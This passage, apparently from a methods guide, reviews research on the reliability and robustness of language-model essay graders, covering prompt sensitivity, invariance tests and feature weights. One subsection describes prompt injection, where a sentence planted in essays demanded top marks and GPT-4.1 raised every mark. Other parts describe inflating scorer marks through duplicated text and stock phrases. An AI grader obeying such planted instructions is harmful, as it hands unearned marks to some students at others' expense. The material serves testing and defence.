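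Sunkavalli found that, at a temperature of 0.7, one or two runs were enough to make a model's marks highly repeatable, but on three of the four ASAP essay questions the marks were still less accurate than a second trained human's. Some models were also much harsher than others. Their average marks for the same Portuguese essays spanned 219 points out of 1,000, even though their marks correlated about equally well with human marks. Running a harsh model again makes its marks more stable but no less harsh, so correcting the bias requires comparing them with human marks.

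### Changing the prompt but not the response

Once the evaluator knows how much the marks vary between runs, they can change the prompt and check whether the marks change by more than that. It is best to change one thing at a time. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) started from one version of GPT-4o with a default prompt, then separately switched to an earlier version, asked for a comment before the mark, and raised the temperature to 1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) says that alternative wordings should keep the same task or rubric, content and answer format. Otherwise the marks may differ because the prompts ask for different things.

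In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) of George Mason University tested how a rubric's tone affects essay marks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked ten American history essays on a scale of 0 to 6, using the official rubric, a positively worded version and a negatively worded version. With the official rubric, the models gave the same mark as humans about 74% of the time. Their marks averaged 0.2 points above the human marks with the positive version and 1.2 points below with the negative version.

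A drop of 1.2 points is a fifth of the scale, which is too large to dismiss. But the result comes from only ten essays, and Pol and Xie used a language model's measure of similarity to check that the three rubrics meant the same thing. Two rubrics can be very similar on such a measure and still set different standards. For example, "Earns a point for explaining the cause" and "loses a point for failing to explain the cause fully" share most of their words, but the second is stricter.

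Sunkavalli also paraphrased the rubrics and checked whether the models kept the same order from harshest to most lenient. In Portuguese, about 94% of model pairs kept their order, compared with about 78% in English. A school that chose a lenient model using one English prompt might find it among the harsher ones with another.

The most detailed prompt experiment comes from Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities, about 50 from each. Human markers had already marked the essays on the British percentage scale, with an average of about 63. The prompts varied in three ways:

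- **Criteria:** no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric for the assignment.
- **Calibration:** no information about typical marks, the share of essays that usually get each grade, or those shares plus a warning that language models bunch their marks near the average.
- **Scoring strategy:** give a mark directly; assess substance, evidence and clarity separately before giving an overall mark; or choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, and then choose a mark within it.

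The combinations make 27 prompts, and each model marked every essay with each prompt. Corsi and colleagues measured error as the square root of the average squared gap between the model's mark and the human one, in percentage points. The table gives the best and worst combinations at each university, and the error from giving every essay the average mark.

| University | Best combination | Error | Worst combination | Error | Average mark for all |
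|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric, grade shares and warning, direct | 5.84 | Claude, no rubric, no calibration, direct | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | GPT, full rubric, no calibration, grade band first | 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric, grade shares, direct | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric, grade shares and warning, direct | 6.40 | Claude, no rubric, no calibration, separate aspects | 10.19 | 7.02 |

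Different parts of the prompt mattered for different models. For Gemini, the criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in error across the 27 prompts. For GPT, the scoring strategy accounted for 35%. For Claude, the strategy accounted for 32% and calibration for 24%. These shares are rough because each rests on only 27 prompts, and the 95% interval for GPT's 35% runs from 8% to 60%. The best prompt also differed between universities. The full rubric was part of the best combination at A and B but not at C, and at B it was also part of the worst.

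Corsi and colleagues conclude that no prompt works best everywhere and that each institution should test prompts on its own essays. The results support that advice, but the gaps in the table overstate the effect of prompts. At every university the best and worst combinations use different models, so the gap reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt. Corsi and colleagues also picked the extremes after seeing the results, which they acknowledge exaggerates the gap. They report no repeat runs with the same prompt, so some of the differences may be run-to-run variation.

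They also write that a bad prompt can remove the useful information from the marks, because the worst combinations did worse than giving everyone the average. But a large error doesn't show that the information is gone. A grader that marked every essay exactly 12 points too low would have an error of 12, worse than the average-mark method at all three universities, yet it would rank every essay correctly, and adding 12 points would make its marks perfect. Their analysis of individual essays suggests a smaller effect. Differences between essays explained most of the variation in marks, while differences between prompts explained only 2.0% for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT. Even so, a shift of two or three points for a whole class would push some students across a grade boundary.

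### Separating several sources of error at once

Generalizability theory is a method for dividing the variance in marks among its sources and predicting how much adding runs, markers or tasks would help. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to 120 pieces of writing by 30 learners of Chinese, who each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained people and seven language models marked the pieces from 0 to 6. For the stories, the variances that affect how students rank were as follows.

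| Source of variance | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Students' overall ability (p) | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| Students doing better on one task than another (pt) | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| Markers favouring different students (pm) | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Markers disagreeing about particular stories, and everything else (ptm) | 0.068 | 0.311 |

The generalizability coefficient is the share of this variance that comes from ability. With nₜ tasks and nₘ markers, it is

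G = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₚₜ/nₜ + σ²ₚₘ/nₘ + σ²ₚₜₘ/(nₜnₘ)).

For one story and one marker, G is 0.57 for humans and 0.39 for models. With two stories and two markers, it rises to 0.75 for humans and 0.65 for models. Extra markers do not reduce the variance between tasks, so if a student wrote only one story, even an unlimited number of models could not raise G above 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.130), or 0.73. For some decisions, setting another task would be better than running another model.

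Song and colleagues used seven different models, so their results show how marks vary between models, not between repeated runs of the same model. Sunkavalli varied both the model and the run, and found that the choice of model accounted for 16.7% of the variance in marks, more than any other source except the essays themselves.

G also excludes harshness that affects all students equally. That is reasonable for ranking students, but deciding who passes requires a stricter version, the dependability coefficient. Gui calculated it for 24 trained scorers, each combining one of six language networks with one of four methods of turning the network's output into a mark. The scorers marked two English exam essays from each of 300 candidates, and the coefficient was about 0.76. So although a trained scorer gives an essay the same mark every time, part of that mark depends on which design the developer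 chose.

### How this compares with human markers

Rerunning a model is like asking a person to mark an essay again after they have forgotten their first mark. Most studies of human markers compare two people, which is closer to comparing two models. So even if a model always repeats its own marks, this does not show that it is more reliable than two human markers who sometimes disagree.

Human agreement also depends on the task. *ARGUE-TIRA*, a paper on a trained scorer, cites QWK values of 0.61 to 0.85 between human markers on different ASAP questions. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, three people all gave the same mark to 77% of answers to 1,151 structured questions, but most of the questions were worth only one or two marks.

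Comparisons of consistency between people and models have given mixed results. Trained human markers were more reliable than the models in the study by Song and colleagues. But Gui describes an earlier study of 30 English essays by Chinese students in which GPT-3.5 was less reliable than four college teachers and GPT-4 was more reliable. In another study, one DeepSeek model was less reliable than human markers and a second was more reliable.

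The evidence on harshness favours people more clearly. Sunkavalli found that on the ASAP essays, the average marks of two trained humans differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven markers will usually span a wider range than two, but after Sunkavalli allowed for this, harshness still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among the humans.

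## Testing small changes in the response

Once an evaluator knows how much a grader's marks vary on identical text, they can test how the marks change when responses are edited. An invariance test for a language-model grader has five steps: choose edits that should not affect the mark, confirm with human markers that they don't, have the grader mark the edited responses, compare the changes in marks with run-to-run variation, and report how many individual marks changed as well as the average change. None of the studies of student work described below completed all five steps, which is one reason their conclusions seem to conflict.

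### Choosing edits that suit the test

Correcting "bacterea" shouldn't change a science mark, but it could fairly raise a mark for written English. But spelling can matter in science too. A student who writes "meitosis" may mean mitosis or meiosis, which are different kinds of cell division, and a biology teacher can't tell which.

Synonyms cause more trouble, because few words are fully interchangeable. If the evaluator changes "bacterea break it down" to "bacterea decompose it", a higher mark would be justified under a rubric that rewards scientific terms, or in an English test that rewards a wide vocabulary, but not under a rubric that is only about the role of each organism. Software working from a thesaurus might turn "the soil gets richer" into "the soil gets wealthier". That is a wrong word in an English test, but a science teacher would probably see what the student meant and leave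 the mark unchanged.

With an analytic rubric, the expected effect also depends on the criterion. Added spelling errors should lower the mark for conventions but not the mark for ideas. The same edited responses can therefore be used for a directional test, which checks that the conventions mark falls, and an invariance test, which checks that the ideas mark stays the same.

### Checking the edits with human markers

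Trained markers should mark the edited responses without knowing what has changed. Each marker should see only one version of any response, mixed in with unedited ones, because a side-by-side comparison draws attention to the edit. Two markers should also mark some of the unedited responses, so the evaluator can measure how much markers disagree when nothing has changed. If an edit shifts the human marks by more than that, it is not neutral, and the evaluator should drop it or treat it as a directional test.

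Human marks alone cannot show whether a small edit should change the score. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which trained raters gave very different marks to texts with and without spelling errors. If science teachers mark down "bacterea" contrary to their own rubric, they are marking unreliably, and their marks are not evidence that spelling is relevant. It helps to ask markers separately, after they finish marking, whether both versions make the same points.

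### Re-marking and finding the cause

The grader should then mark the edited responses and re-mark the unedited ones, under the same conditions and the same number of times. If more marks change after the edit than when the unedited responses are re-marked, the grader is reacting to the edit.

The scoring model may be reacting to something other than the feature the evaluator meant to test, though. Rewriting an essay in informal language also changes its sentence structure, its length and most of its words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested small edits to 919 medical exam questions that each described a patient. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender, but it also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

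Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with neutral paraphrases that change about the same share of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical decisions this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect clearly larger than that of paraphrasing. The method can still detect real effects, and they used it to find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

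Someone testing an essay grader can find out whether harmless edits change marks by comparing the edited essay's marks with those from re-runs of the original. To test whether a particular edit, such as making the language informal, changes marks more than other rewording would, they need to compare it with paraphrases. A grader whose marks change with every paraphrase fails an invariance test even if it has no particular bias against informal writing, because a student who lost a mark has the same complaint either way.

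### Why the average can hide the changes

Suppose an evaluator corrects the spelling in 100 science answers marked from 1 to 4. Twenty marks rise by one, 20 fall by one and 60 stay the same. The average change is zero even though 40% of the marks changed, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the grader was stable.

Suppose also that 15% of marks change when the grader marks the unedited answers again. The edit then accounts for about 25 of the 40 percentage points. The share of answers that the edit affected could be higher, because some of those marks might have changed anyway. If the edit changed the mark of every answer it affected, and the rest varied at the usual 15%, that share would be 0.25 / 0.85, or 29%.

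With 100 answers, the estimate is also rough. If the two percentages were independent, the 95% margin on their difference would be

1.96 × √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 100] ≈ 0.12,

so the true excess could be anywhere from 13 to 37 points. The percentages are not really independent, since both come from the same answers. Yang and colleagues handle this by drawing many random samples of the items, with replacement, and calculating the difference between the two conditions in each sample.

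If neutral paraphrases of the same size changed 35% of the marks, then 20 of the 25 points would reflect a general sensitivity to wording and only 5 would be due to spelling. That sensitivity would be an important finding about the grader, but it would not show a bias against poor spellers.

The changes matter most near a pass mark. The table shows one way the 40 changes could be distributed if students need a 3 to pass.

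| Mark before the edit | Answers | Rose by one | Fell by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | – | 7 |

After the edit, ten students who had failed pass and ten who had passed fail, though the number passing stays at 60 and the class average at 2.7. If re-running the scorer on the unedited essays changed scores in the same pattern, seven or eight students would switch between pass and fail without any edit. A report of an invariance test should therefore give the number of scores that rose, scores that fell and pass/fail results that changed, each next to the figure for a re-run.

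Counting changed marks misses any shift too small to turn one whole mark into another. If an edit lowers a grader's chance of giving a 3 from 95% to 85%, the student will usually get a 3 both times. Grading each version several times and comparing the average marks can reveal such a shift. Adding errors to some responses and correcting them in others helps to distinguish a consistent penalty for errors from general instability.

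Evaluators also need more than a statistically insignificant difference to claim that marks stayed the same, because the sample may have been too small to detect a change. In an equivalence test, they first state the largest average shift that would be harmless, then check whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, where GPT-4o reviewed 508 conference papers. Typing errors and disorganised text lowered its overall rating by an average of 0.04 on a scale of 1 to 10, well within their limit of one point.

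But removing key details of a paper's methods lowered GPT-4o's rating by only 0.07, also within the limit. The small effect of typing errors on its ratings is not very reassuring when a serious fault barely changed them either. An invariance test therefore needs a directional test beside it. It also needs a count of individual changes, because the 40 changes in the invented class would pass an equivalence test on the average.

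### Spelling errors in a purpose-built system

The best results for stability come from Walsh and Ivan's scorer for tests of teamwork and similar skills. They chose 545 responses from 318 students, covering all 30 questions and nearly the full range of marks, then altered each response and scored it again. The table gives the average score on a scale of 1 to 5. Cohen's d is the change relative to the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

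| Edit | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Random errors in 10% of characters | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 35% of characters | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Whole response duplicated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 | 0.01 |
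| Stock phrase added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Wrong question, same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Wrong question, different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

The average hardly moved until errors affected more than about 30% of characters, by which point a person would struggle to read the text. The software swapped, deleted or inserted letters at random, and the errors were much denser than those in ordinary student writing. Real misspellings can cause a different problem, since a student may write one correct word in place of another, such as "dessert" for "desert". Even so, a scorer that tolerates errors in 30% of characters seems unlikely to be very sensitive to an ordinary misspelling such as "bacterea".

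Walsh and Ivan also had GPT-5 mini rewrite the responses in simpler or more complex language. The average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. They describe the effect of vocabulary and sentence structure as very small, which is fair for moderate rewrites, but a difference of a third of a mark between the extremes is noticeable on a five-point scale. Some of that difference may be deserved, because the simplest versions averaged 42 words, compared with 49 for the most complex, and may have lost some content.

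The results have two main limits. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and examined only their own system. They also report average scores without counting how many individual scores changed, and they did not score the unedited responses a second time. The average score rose slightly when 10% of the characters were wrong. The system is very unlikely to reward misspelling, so averages in this experiment probably vary by about a tenth of a mark for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. Individual scores could vary much more.

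### Informal and non-native writing

Prompted graders did worse when researchers changed the style of whole responses. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers, 20 each for maths, programming and argumentative essays. They then made three edited versions of each, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, for a total of 180. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the originals and the edited versions from 1 to 10. The researchers prompted the models to judge only whether the content was correct and not to penalise grammar, spelling, informality or writing style.

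The essays lost marks anyway. The table shows the average loss.

| Edit to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In maths and programming, most losses were close to zero. Only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, which could easily be chance.

Jadhav and colleagues did not re-run the graders on unedited text, but run-to-run variation cannot explain the largest loss, which occurred when Llama graded essays with informal language. Marks were whole numbers, so the reported average and spread are possible only if at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points and none gained. The smallest loss, which occurred when Qwen graded essays with grammar errors, is less certain. The reported figures mean that six essays lost one point and the other 14 kept their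 marks, so a re-run would have been useful there.

Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays, which is not comparable with the much smaller values in the previous table because the two studies calculated d differently. Jadhav and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of the changes. That spread is tiny when nearly every essay loses the same amount, which makes d very large. The loss itself is two points out of ten, which is still serious.

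It is less clear whether the essays deserved to lose marks, because nobody marked the rewritten versions to check. An informal solution to 2x + 5 = 13 can still contain every step, but an informal rewrite of an argument may be vaguer than the original. Many essay rubrics also reward an appropriate tone, though the prompt in this experiment ruled that out. The stable maths marks may make the models look more reliable than they are, because the models gave nearly full marks to most maths answers whatever the style. Their maths marks had almost no correlation with those the researchers had assigned, so including some wrong answers would have been useful.

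Jadhav and colleagues tested only one set of prompt instructions, which did not remove the bias, and concluded that the bias is too deep for prompt instructions to remove. They never ran the graders without those instructions, so their results don't show whether the instructions reduced the penalty. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

### Synonyms that changed the meaning

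Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested Qwen 2.5 72B on SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers to science questions, with human labels such as "correct" and "contradictory". The prompt included the question, a reference answer and the labels. They used software to alter the answers and checked how well the model's labels still matched the human ones. Paraphrases and stray hyphens had almost no effect. Typing errors, errors typical of scanned text and extra words reduced agreement, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it most.

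Some of the supposed synonyms changed the meaning of the answer, so not every recorded mistake shows that the grader can't handle a different choice of word. Asked what happens when someone closes a switch in a circuit, one student wrote, "The motor will go on." The software changed this to "The alarm will go off." The model rightly marked the new answer incorrect, but the experiment counted this as a mistake because the edited answer kept its original label.

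Another student had explained that topaz was the hardest of several minerals because none of the tools could scratch it. After the substitutions, the answer contained the phrase "none others them same materials". The model marked the answer wrong, as a human might have, but its stated reason was that the student had named quartz, a word that was not in the answer.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that changed meaning and broken grammar may explain the drop in performance. They had no human marks for the edited answers, so they cannot tell the grader's errors from those of the synonym software. The model still performed well on paraphrases, which are better evidence about the effect of wording because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning.

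### Repeated and padded text

Duplicating a response reliably fooled some trained scorers, and it still works on at least one recent design. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on about 15,500 school essays marked from 1 to 6. The paper's title calls it a large language model, but it is a trained scorer in the sense used here. It agreed very well with human markers on about 10,000 other essays, with a QWK of 0.87. Submitting two copies of each of these essays as one response raised the mark by an average of 0.93, and three copies raised it by 1.28.

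Nearly 80% of individual essays gained at least one whole point from a second copy, and about 10% gained two. Essays that humans had given a 3 or a 4 gained about a point on average, while those with a 6 had little room to rise. The gains for middling essays would do the most harm, because many decisions depend on telling those essays apart.

Other kinds of padding lowered the same scorer's marks. Adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays to the end lowered the mark by an average of 0.09, and adding a paragraph of impressive-sounding nonsense lowered it by 0.05. The trigger phrases that raised marks in older neural scorers came from a search designed to find them, so these results do not show that a similar search would fail against DeBERTa.

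With Walsh and Ivan's scorer, by contrast, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 after duplication. They suggest that systems built on language models may overcome the old dependence on length. That is plausible for their design, which scores particular behaviours, because a second copy adds no new behaviour. But their responses averaged 54 words and answered questions about teamwork, so their results and DeBERTa's come from different tests and kinds of text as well as different scorers.

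Length may count for less with prompted graders. Mathew and colleagues found that GPT and Llama models tended to give short or underdeveloped essays higher marks than human markers did. However, they compared different essays and did not change the length of any of them. A grader that scores short essays higher than humans do might still reward padding in a long one.

It is harder to judge whether a stock phrase should raise the score. Walsh and Ivan added a sentence in which the writer promised to approach the situation respectfully and without judgment, and the average score rose by 0.17. The sentence is relevant to a test of interpersonal skills, so some credit may be fair, but any student could memorise it. The standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02. An equal gain for every response would have left it unchanged, so weak responses probably gained more than the average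 and strong ones less.

### Off-topic answers

Walsh and Ivan's scorer correctly gave lower marks to responses paired with the wrong question. The average fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same one. When the skill was the same, just 13% of responses got the lowest possible score. A good answer about collaboration contains much of what earns marks on any question about collaboration, so a student could get some marks with a prepared answer that ignored the scenario.

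Deng and colleagues found a similar leniency in a prompted grader, which often gave partial credit to answers that humans had labelled irrelevant. They also replaced students' answers with the single word "solution". The grader usually rejected it, but gave full or partial credit in 9.6% of cases. In one case, it credited the student with explaining that the solutions in two cups would have the same mass because their concentrations were equal. It had apparently taken this explanation from the question and the reference answer. The same error could raise the marks of real students who give incomplete answers, but the one-word test doesn't measure how often this happens.

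### Instructions to the grader inside a response

A prompted grader receives the rubric and the student's work in the same text. A student can exploit this by writing an instruction to the grader in the response, which is called prompt injection. No rubric gives credit for such an instruction, so adding one should not raise the mark.

In a small experiment reported in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) took 100 ninth-grade essays from Estonian trial exams and added a sentence to each demanding the highest mark. GPT-4.1 graded them without being warned to ignore instructions in the essays. Every mark rose, by 2 to 16 points out of 27, and by 6.43 on average. The model's marks for all the ninth-grade essays had averaged about 18, so if the sample was typical, the added sentence gained roughly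 70% of the points still available.

Deng and colleagues reported much better results, with Qwen rejecting over 90% of responses that contained instructions or praised their own quality. The different designs explain at least part of this gap. Deng and colleagues replaced the whole answer with the planted text, so the model had nothing else to mark and could reject it as irrelevant. Karjus and colleagues left a real essay in place, so the planted text only had to raise its score. A student trying to cheat would probably also submit a real essay, so the Estonian result is more worrying.

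This result is also the easier one to misread, because it concerns a single model from April 2025 and a prompt with no protection against planted instructions. Karjus and colleagues describe the experiment as unsystematic. They suggest telling the grader to treat everything inside the essay's boundaries as material to mark, and they expect that a human reader would catch most attempts. They tested neither defence, but a school can easily do so by planting an instruction in a few old essays and marking them with its own prompt.

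### How far marks really move

The common claim that a trivial edit can greatly change an AI grade is well supported for planted instructions and, in some trained scorers, for duplicated text. It also has some support for essays rewritten in an informal or non-native style, though changing the register of an entire essay is not a trivial edit. The evidence is against the claim for ordinary spelling mistakes, which barely changed the purpose-built system's scores on average. Two prompted models deducted no more than 0.6 points out of 10 for spelling and grammar errors combined.

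Individual marks may still be unreliable. A penalty that falls on nearly every essay, such as Llama's for informal language, shows up clearly in an average, but rises and falls that cancel out do not. The language-model studies mostly reported averages or overall agreement, so the number of students who would move from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, is still largely unmeasured.

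## Finding which features drive the mark

An invariance test checks features that should not affect the mark at all. Other features should affect it, but only a little. A history essay may fairly lose marks for poor spelling, so a lower mark for spelling errors is not by itself evidence of a fault. The evaluator also needs to compare how much spelling errors lower the mark with how much a weaker argument does.

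### Intended and effective weight

The intended weight of a feature is the share of the mark that it should determine. Its effective weight is how far the grader's mark moves when that feature alone changes. To measure it, the evaluator takes n essays and prepares a second version of each, with one criterion a band lower and everything else the same. The effective weight of that criterion is the average loss,

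e = (1/n) × Σ [M(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ′)],

where M is the grader's mark, xᵢ is an original essay and xᵢ′ is its altered version.

An invented rubric weights argument, evidence, organisation and conventions (spelling, punctuation and grammar) at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Each criterion is scored in bands from 1 to 4, and the mark is the weighted average of the bands, so lowering one criterion by one band should lower the mark by that criterion's weight (0.5 for argument). The evaluator tests this and finds the following.

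| Criterion | Intended loss | Actual loss | Actual ÷ intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Evidence | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Organisation | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Conventions | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |

The grader gives conventions eight times their rubric weight and argument less than half of its rubric weight. This can reverse the order of two students. Suppose both are in band 3 for evidence and organisation, but the first has a 4 for argument and a 1 for conventions, while the second has a 2 for argument and a 4 for conventions. Under the rubric, the first student gets 3.40 and the second gets 2.55. If each step up a band adds the same amount to the grader's mark, the first student gains 0.40 on the second for argument but loses 1.20 for conventions, and ends up 0.80 behind.

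Small weights are hard to measure. With the run-to-run error of 0.4 marks used in earlier examples, 50 pairs of essays give a 95% margin of about ±0.16 on the average loss. That is precise enough to show that errors in conventions lower the mark by far more than 0.05, but not to distinguish a loss of 0.05 from no loss. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 490 pairs.

A grader can also mark a trait harshly without giving it too much weight. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports that language models often mark traits such as grammar and conventions more harshly than human markers do. If a grader put every essay one band too low for conventions, and software then combined the bands using the invented rubric's weights, every student would lose 0.05 and their order would not change. Conventions have too much weight only if the difference between good and poor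 conventions changes the mark too much.

The intended weights are not always obvious either. On ASAP question 7, a narrative about patience, markers score ideas, organisation, style and conventions. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) describes a rubric that scores ideas from 0 to 6 and the other criteria from 0 to 3, so ideas make up 40% of the total and the others 20% each. Mathew and colleagues used totals from 0 to 12 for the same essays, which would fit four equal criteria at 25% each. With either set of weights, conventions should count for far more here than in the invented rubric.

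A holistic rubric usually gives no percentages, so the evaluator can ask trained markers to mark the altered essays and use the average marks lost for each alteration as the intended weights. This assumes the markers follow the rubric, which they may not.

### Why regression can mislead

The evaluator can also estimate weights without editing anything. They measure features such as length, error rate and vocabulary level in essays that the grader has already marked, and then fit a regression:

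mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ + error.

Each coefficient estimates how much the mark changes when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Fitting the same equation to human marks shows which features the automated grader and the human markers appear to weight differently.

Features rarely vary separately in real essays, which makes it hard to tell which ones drive the mark. Suppose a grader's marks depend only on the quality of the argument, which has a correlation of 0.8 with essay length. The evaluator cannot measure argument quality directly, so they use a proxy, such as a count of reasoning words, and half the variation in that count is noise. If all the variables are standardized, a regression of marks on length and the proxy gives coefficients of 0.59 for length and 0.37 for the proxy. Length seems to matter most, although the grader ignores it, because it helps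 predict the differences in argument quality that the proxy misses. Adding more essays would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

Correlated features also make the coefficients less stable. If the other features explain a share R² of a feature's variance, the standard error of its coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²). For two features that correlate at 0.9, the factor is 2.3, so their order of importance could easily differ between two samples of essays.

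Controlled edits, often called counterfactual edits, avoid this problem because the evaluator decides what varies. In the example, the evaluator would lengthen the essays by repeating earlier points, and the marks would stay the same. But spelling is much easier to isolate than argument, because weakening an argument also changes the words and often the length. Wang and colleagues left content out of their experiment for this reason. Dividing the mark among individual words, as Singla and colleagues did, is no substitute, because the quality of an argument doesn't reside in particular words.

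The two methods work best together. Regression on a large set of essays can identify features that may drive the mark, and editing those features can test whether they do.

### Conventions marks that seemed to follow cohesion and length

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) shows how hard regression results can be to interpret. The study used about 13,000 responses to each of three writing tasks for American students in grades 6 and 8. Human markers had given each response one mark for Expression and another for Conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe trained a separate DeBERTa model for each task and trait, six in all, and the models agreed well with the human marks (QWK of about 0.78 to 0.89).

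Hemenway and Wolfe then measured 61 features of each response and tried to predict the models' marks from them. A model that predicts another model's output is called a surrogate, and its weights are informative only if its predictions are accurate. A linear regression on six groups of features explained 33% to 57% of the variance in the models' marks. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and so can capture thresholds and interactions, explained 81% to 95% on responses not used to train it. They therefore interpreted only the random forest.

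They did this with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. In the earlier toy scorer, "grass" adds 1 mark if it comes first and 3 if "soil" is already there, so its share is the average, again 2 of the 3 marks. A feature's overall importance is the average size of its shares over many responses, ignoring sign.

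Features that matched the rubric made up 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 features for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. The most important feature in all six models was "cohesion strength", which combines the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Another top feature, "response completeness", rises with the number of sentences up to five. Both partly measure length. Within each task, the Expression and Conventions models also shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features.

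Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible explanations for why the models appeared to mark conventions by counting sentences. The models may really have relied on general signs of good writing. The grammar features may have been too crude, since they covered a few punctuation slips, a limited check of subject–verb agreement and some measures of consistency. Or one researcher's list of which features matched the rubric may have left some out.

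The second explanation seems at least as likely as the first. None of the mechanics measures described in the study checks spelling, so if a model lowered its marks for misspellings, none of the 61 features would have matched that penalty. The surrogate would have had to use something correlated with spelling, such as length or cohesion. The study also fitted no surrogate to the human marks, so it can't show whether the models departed from their markers or copied them. Adding spelling and grammar errors to the responses would test the second explanation more directly. If the Conventions marks fell sharply and the Expression marks did not, the low figure of 12% to 18% would reflect the choice of features more than the models' behaviour.

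### Errors and length in the marks of people and language models

Regression suggests that prompted graders give too much weight to language. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference study, compared the language model Qwen with human markers on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students, using 16 features of the text. The overall marks were highly consistent, but Qwen gave more weight to grammatical accuracy, advanced vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in high-scoring essays. The human markers tolerated minor errors and put more emphasis on content and how the essay looked on the page.

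The conference study is probably part of the same project as *Opening the blackbox of LLM-based automated essay scoring*, a 2026 journal article by Wang, Chen, Huang and Lai. According to Hemenway and Wolfe, that article compares how much weight human and AI markers give to grammatical accuracy, lexical sophistication, syntactic complexity and content, and the conference study names the same features. This overlap doesn't prove that the two are connected, but it would be unwise to count them as independent findings.

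In Qwen's marks, advanced vocabulary also made up for errors in grammar and spelling. If so, how much an error lowers the mark depends on the rest of the essay, and a single weight for spelling would be too high for some students and too low for others. The human markers' weights were not ideal either, because they gave credit for the look of the page, which would be irrelevant to most definitions of writing ability. An automated grader that matched these markers exactly would have the same fault.

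Kundu and Barbosa found a similar contrast two years earlier, when they compared human marks with those of GPT-3.5 and Llama on ASAP questions 1 and 7. The human markers generally gave higher marks to longer essays with more connectives, regardless of spelling and grammar mistakes. The models detected the mistakes reliably and seemed to take them into account. No single feature correlated strongly with either set of marks. Since the rubrics mention conventions, Kundu and Barbosa suggest that the markers often overlooked parts of the rubrics.

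Whether the models gave too much weight to errors therefore depends on the standard. They gave errors more weight than the markers did, but the markers may have given them too little, judged against a rubric that gives conventions 20%. The evidence against the markers is not conclusive, because long essays offer more opportunities for mistakes. Ten errors in 500 words show better control than five in 100, so the number of errors could be unrelated to the mark even if the markers penalised a high error rate.

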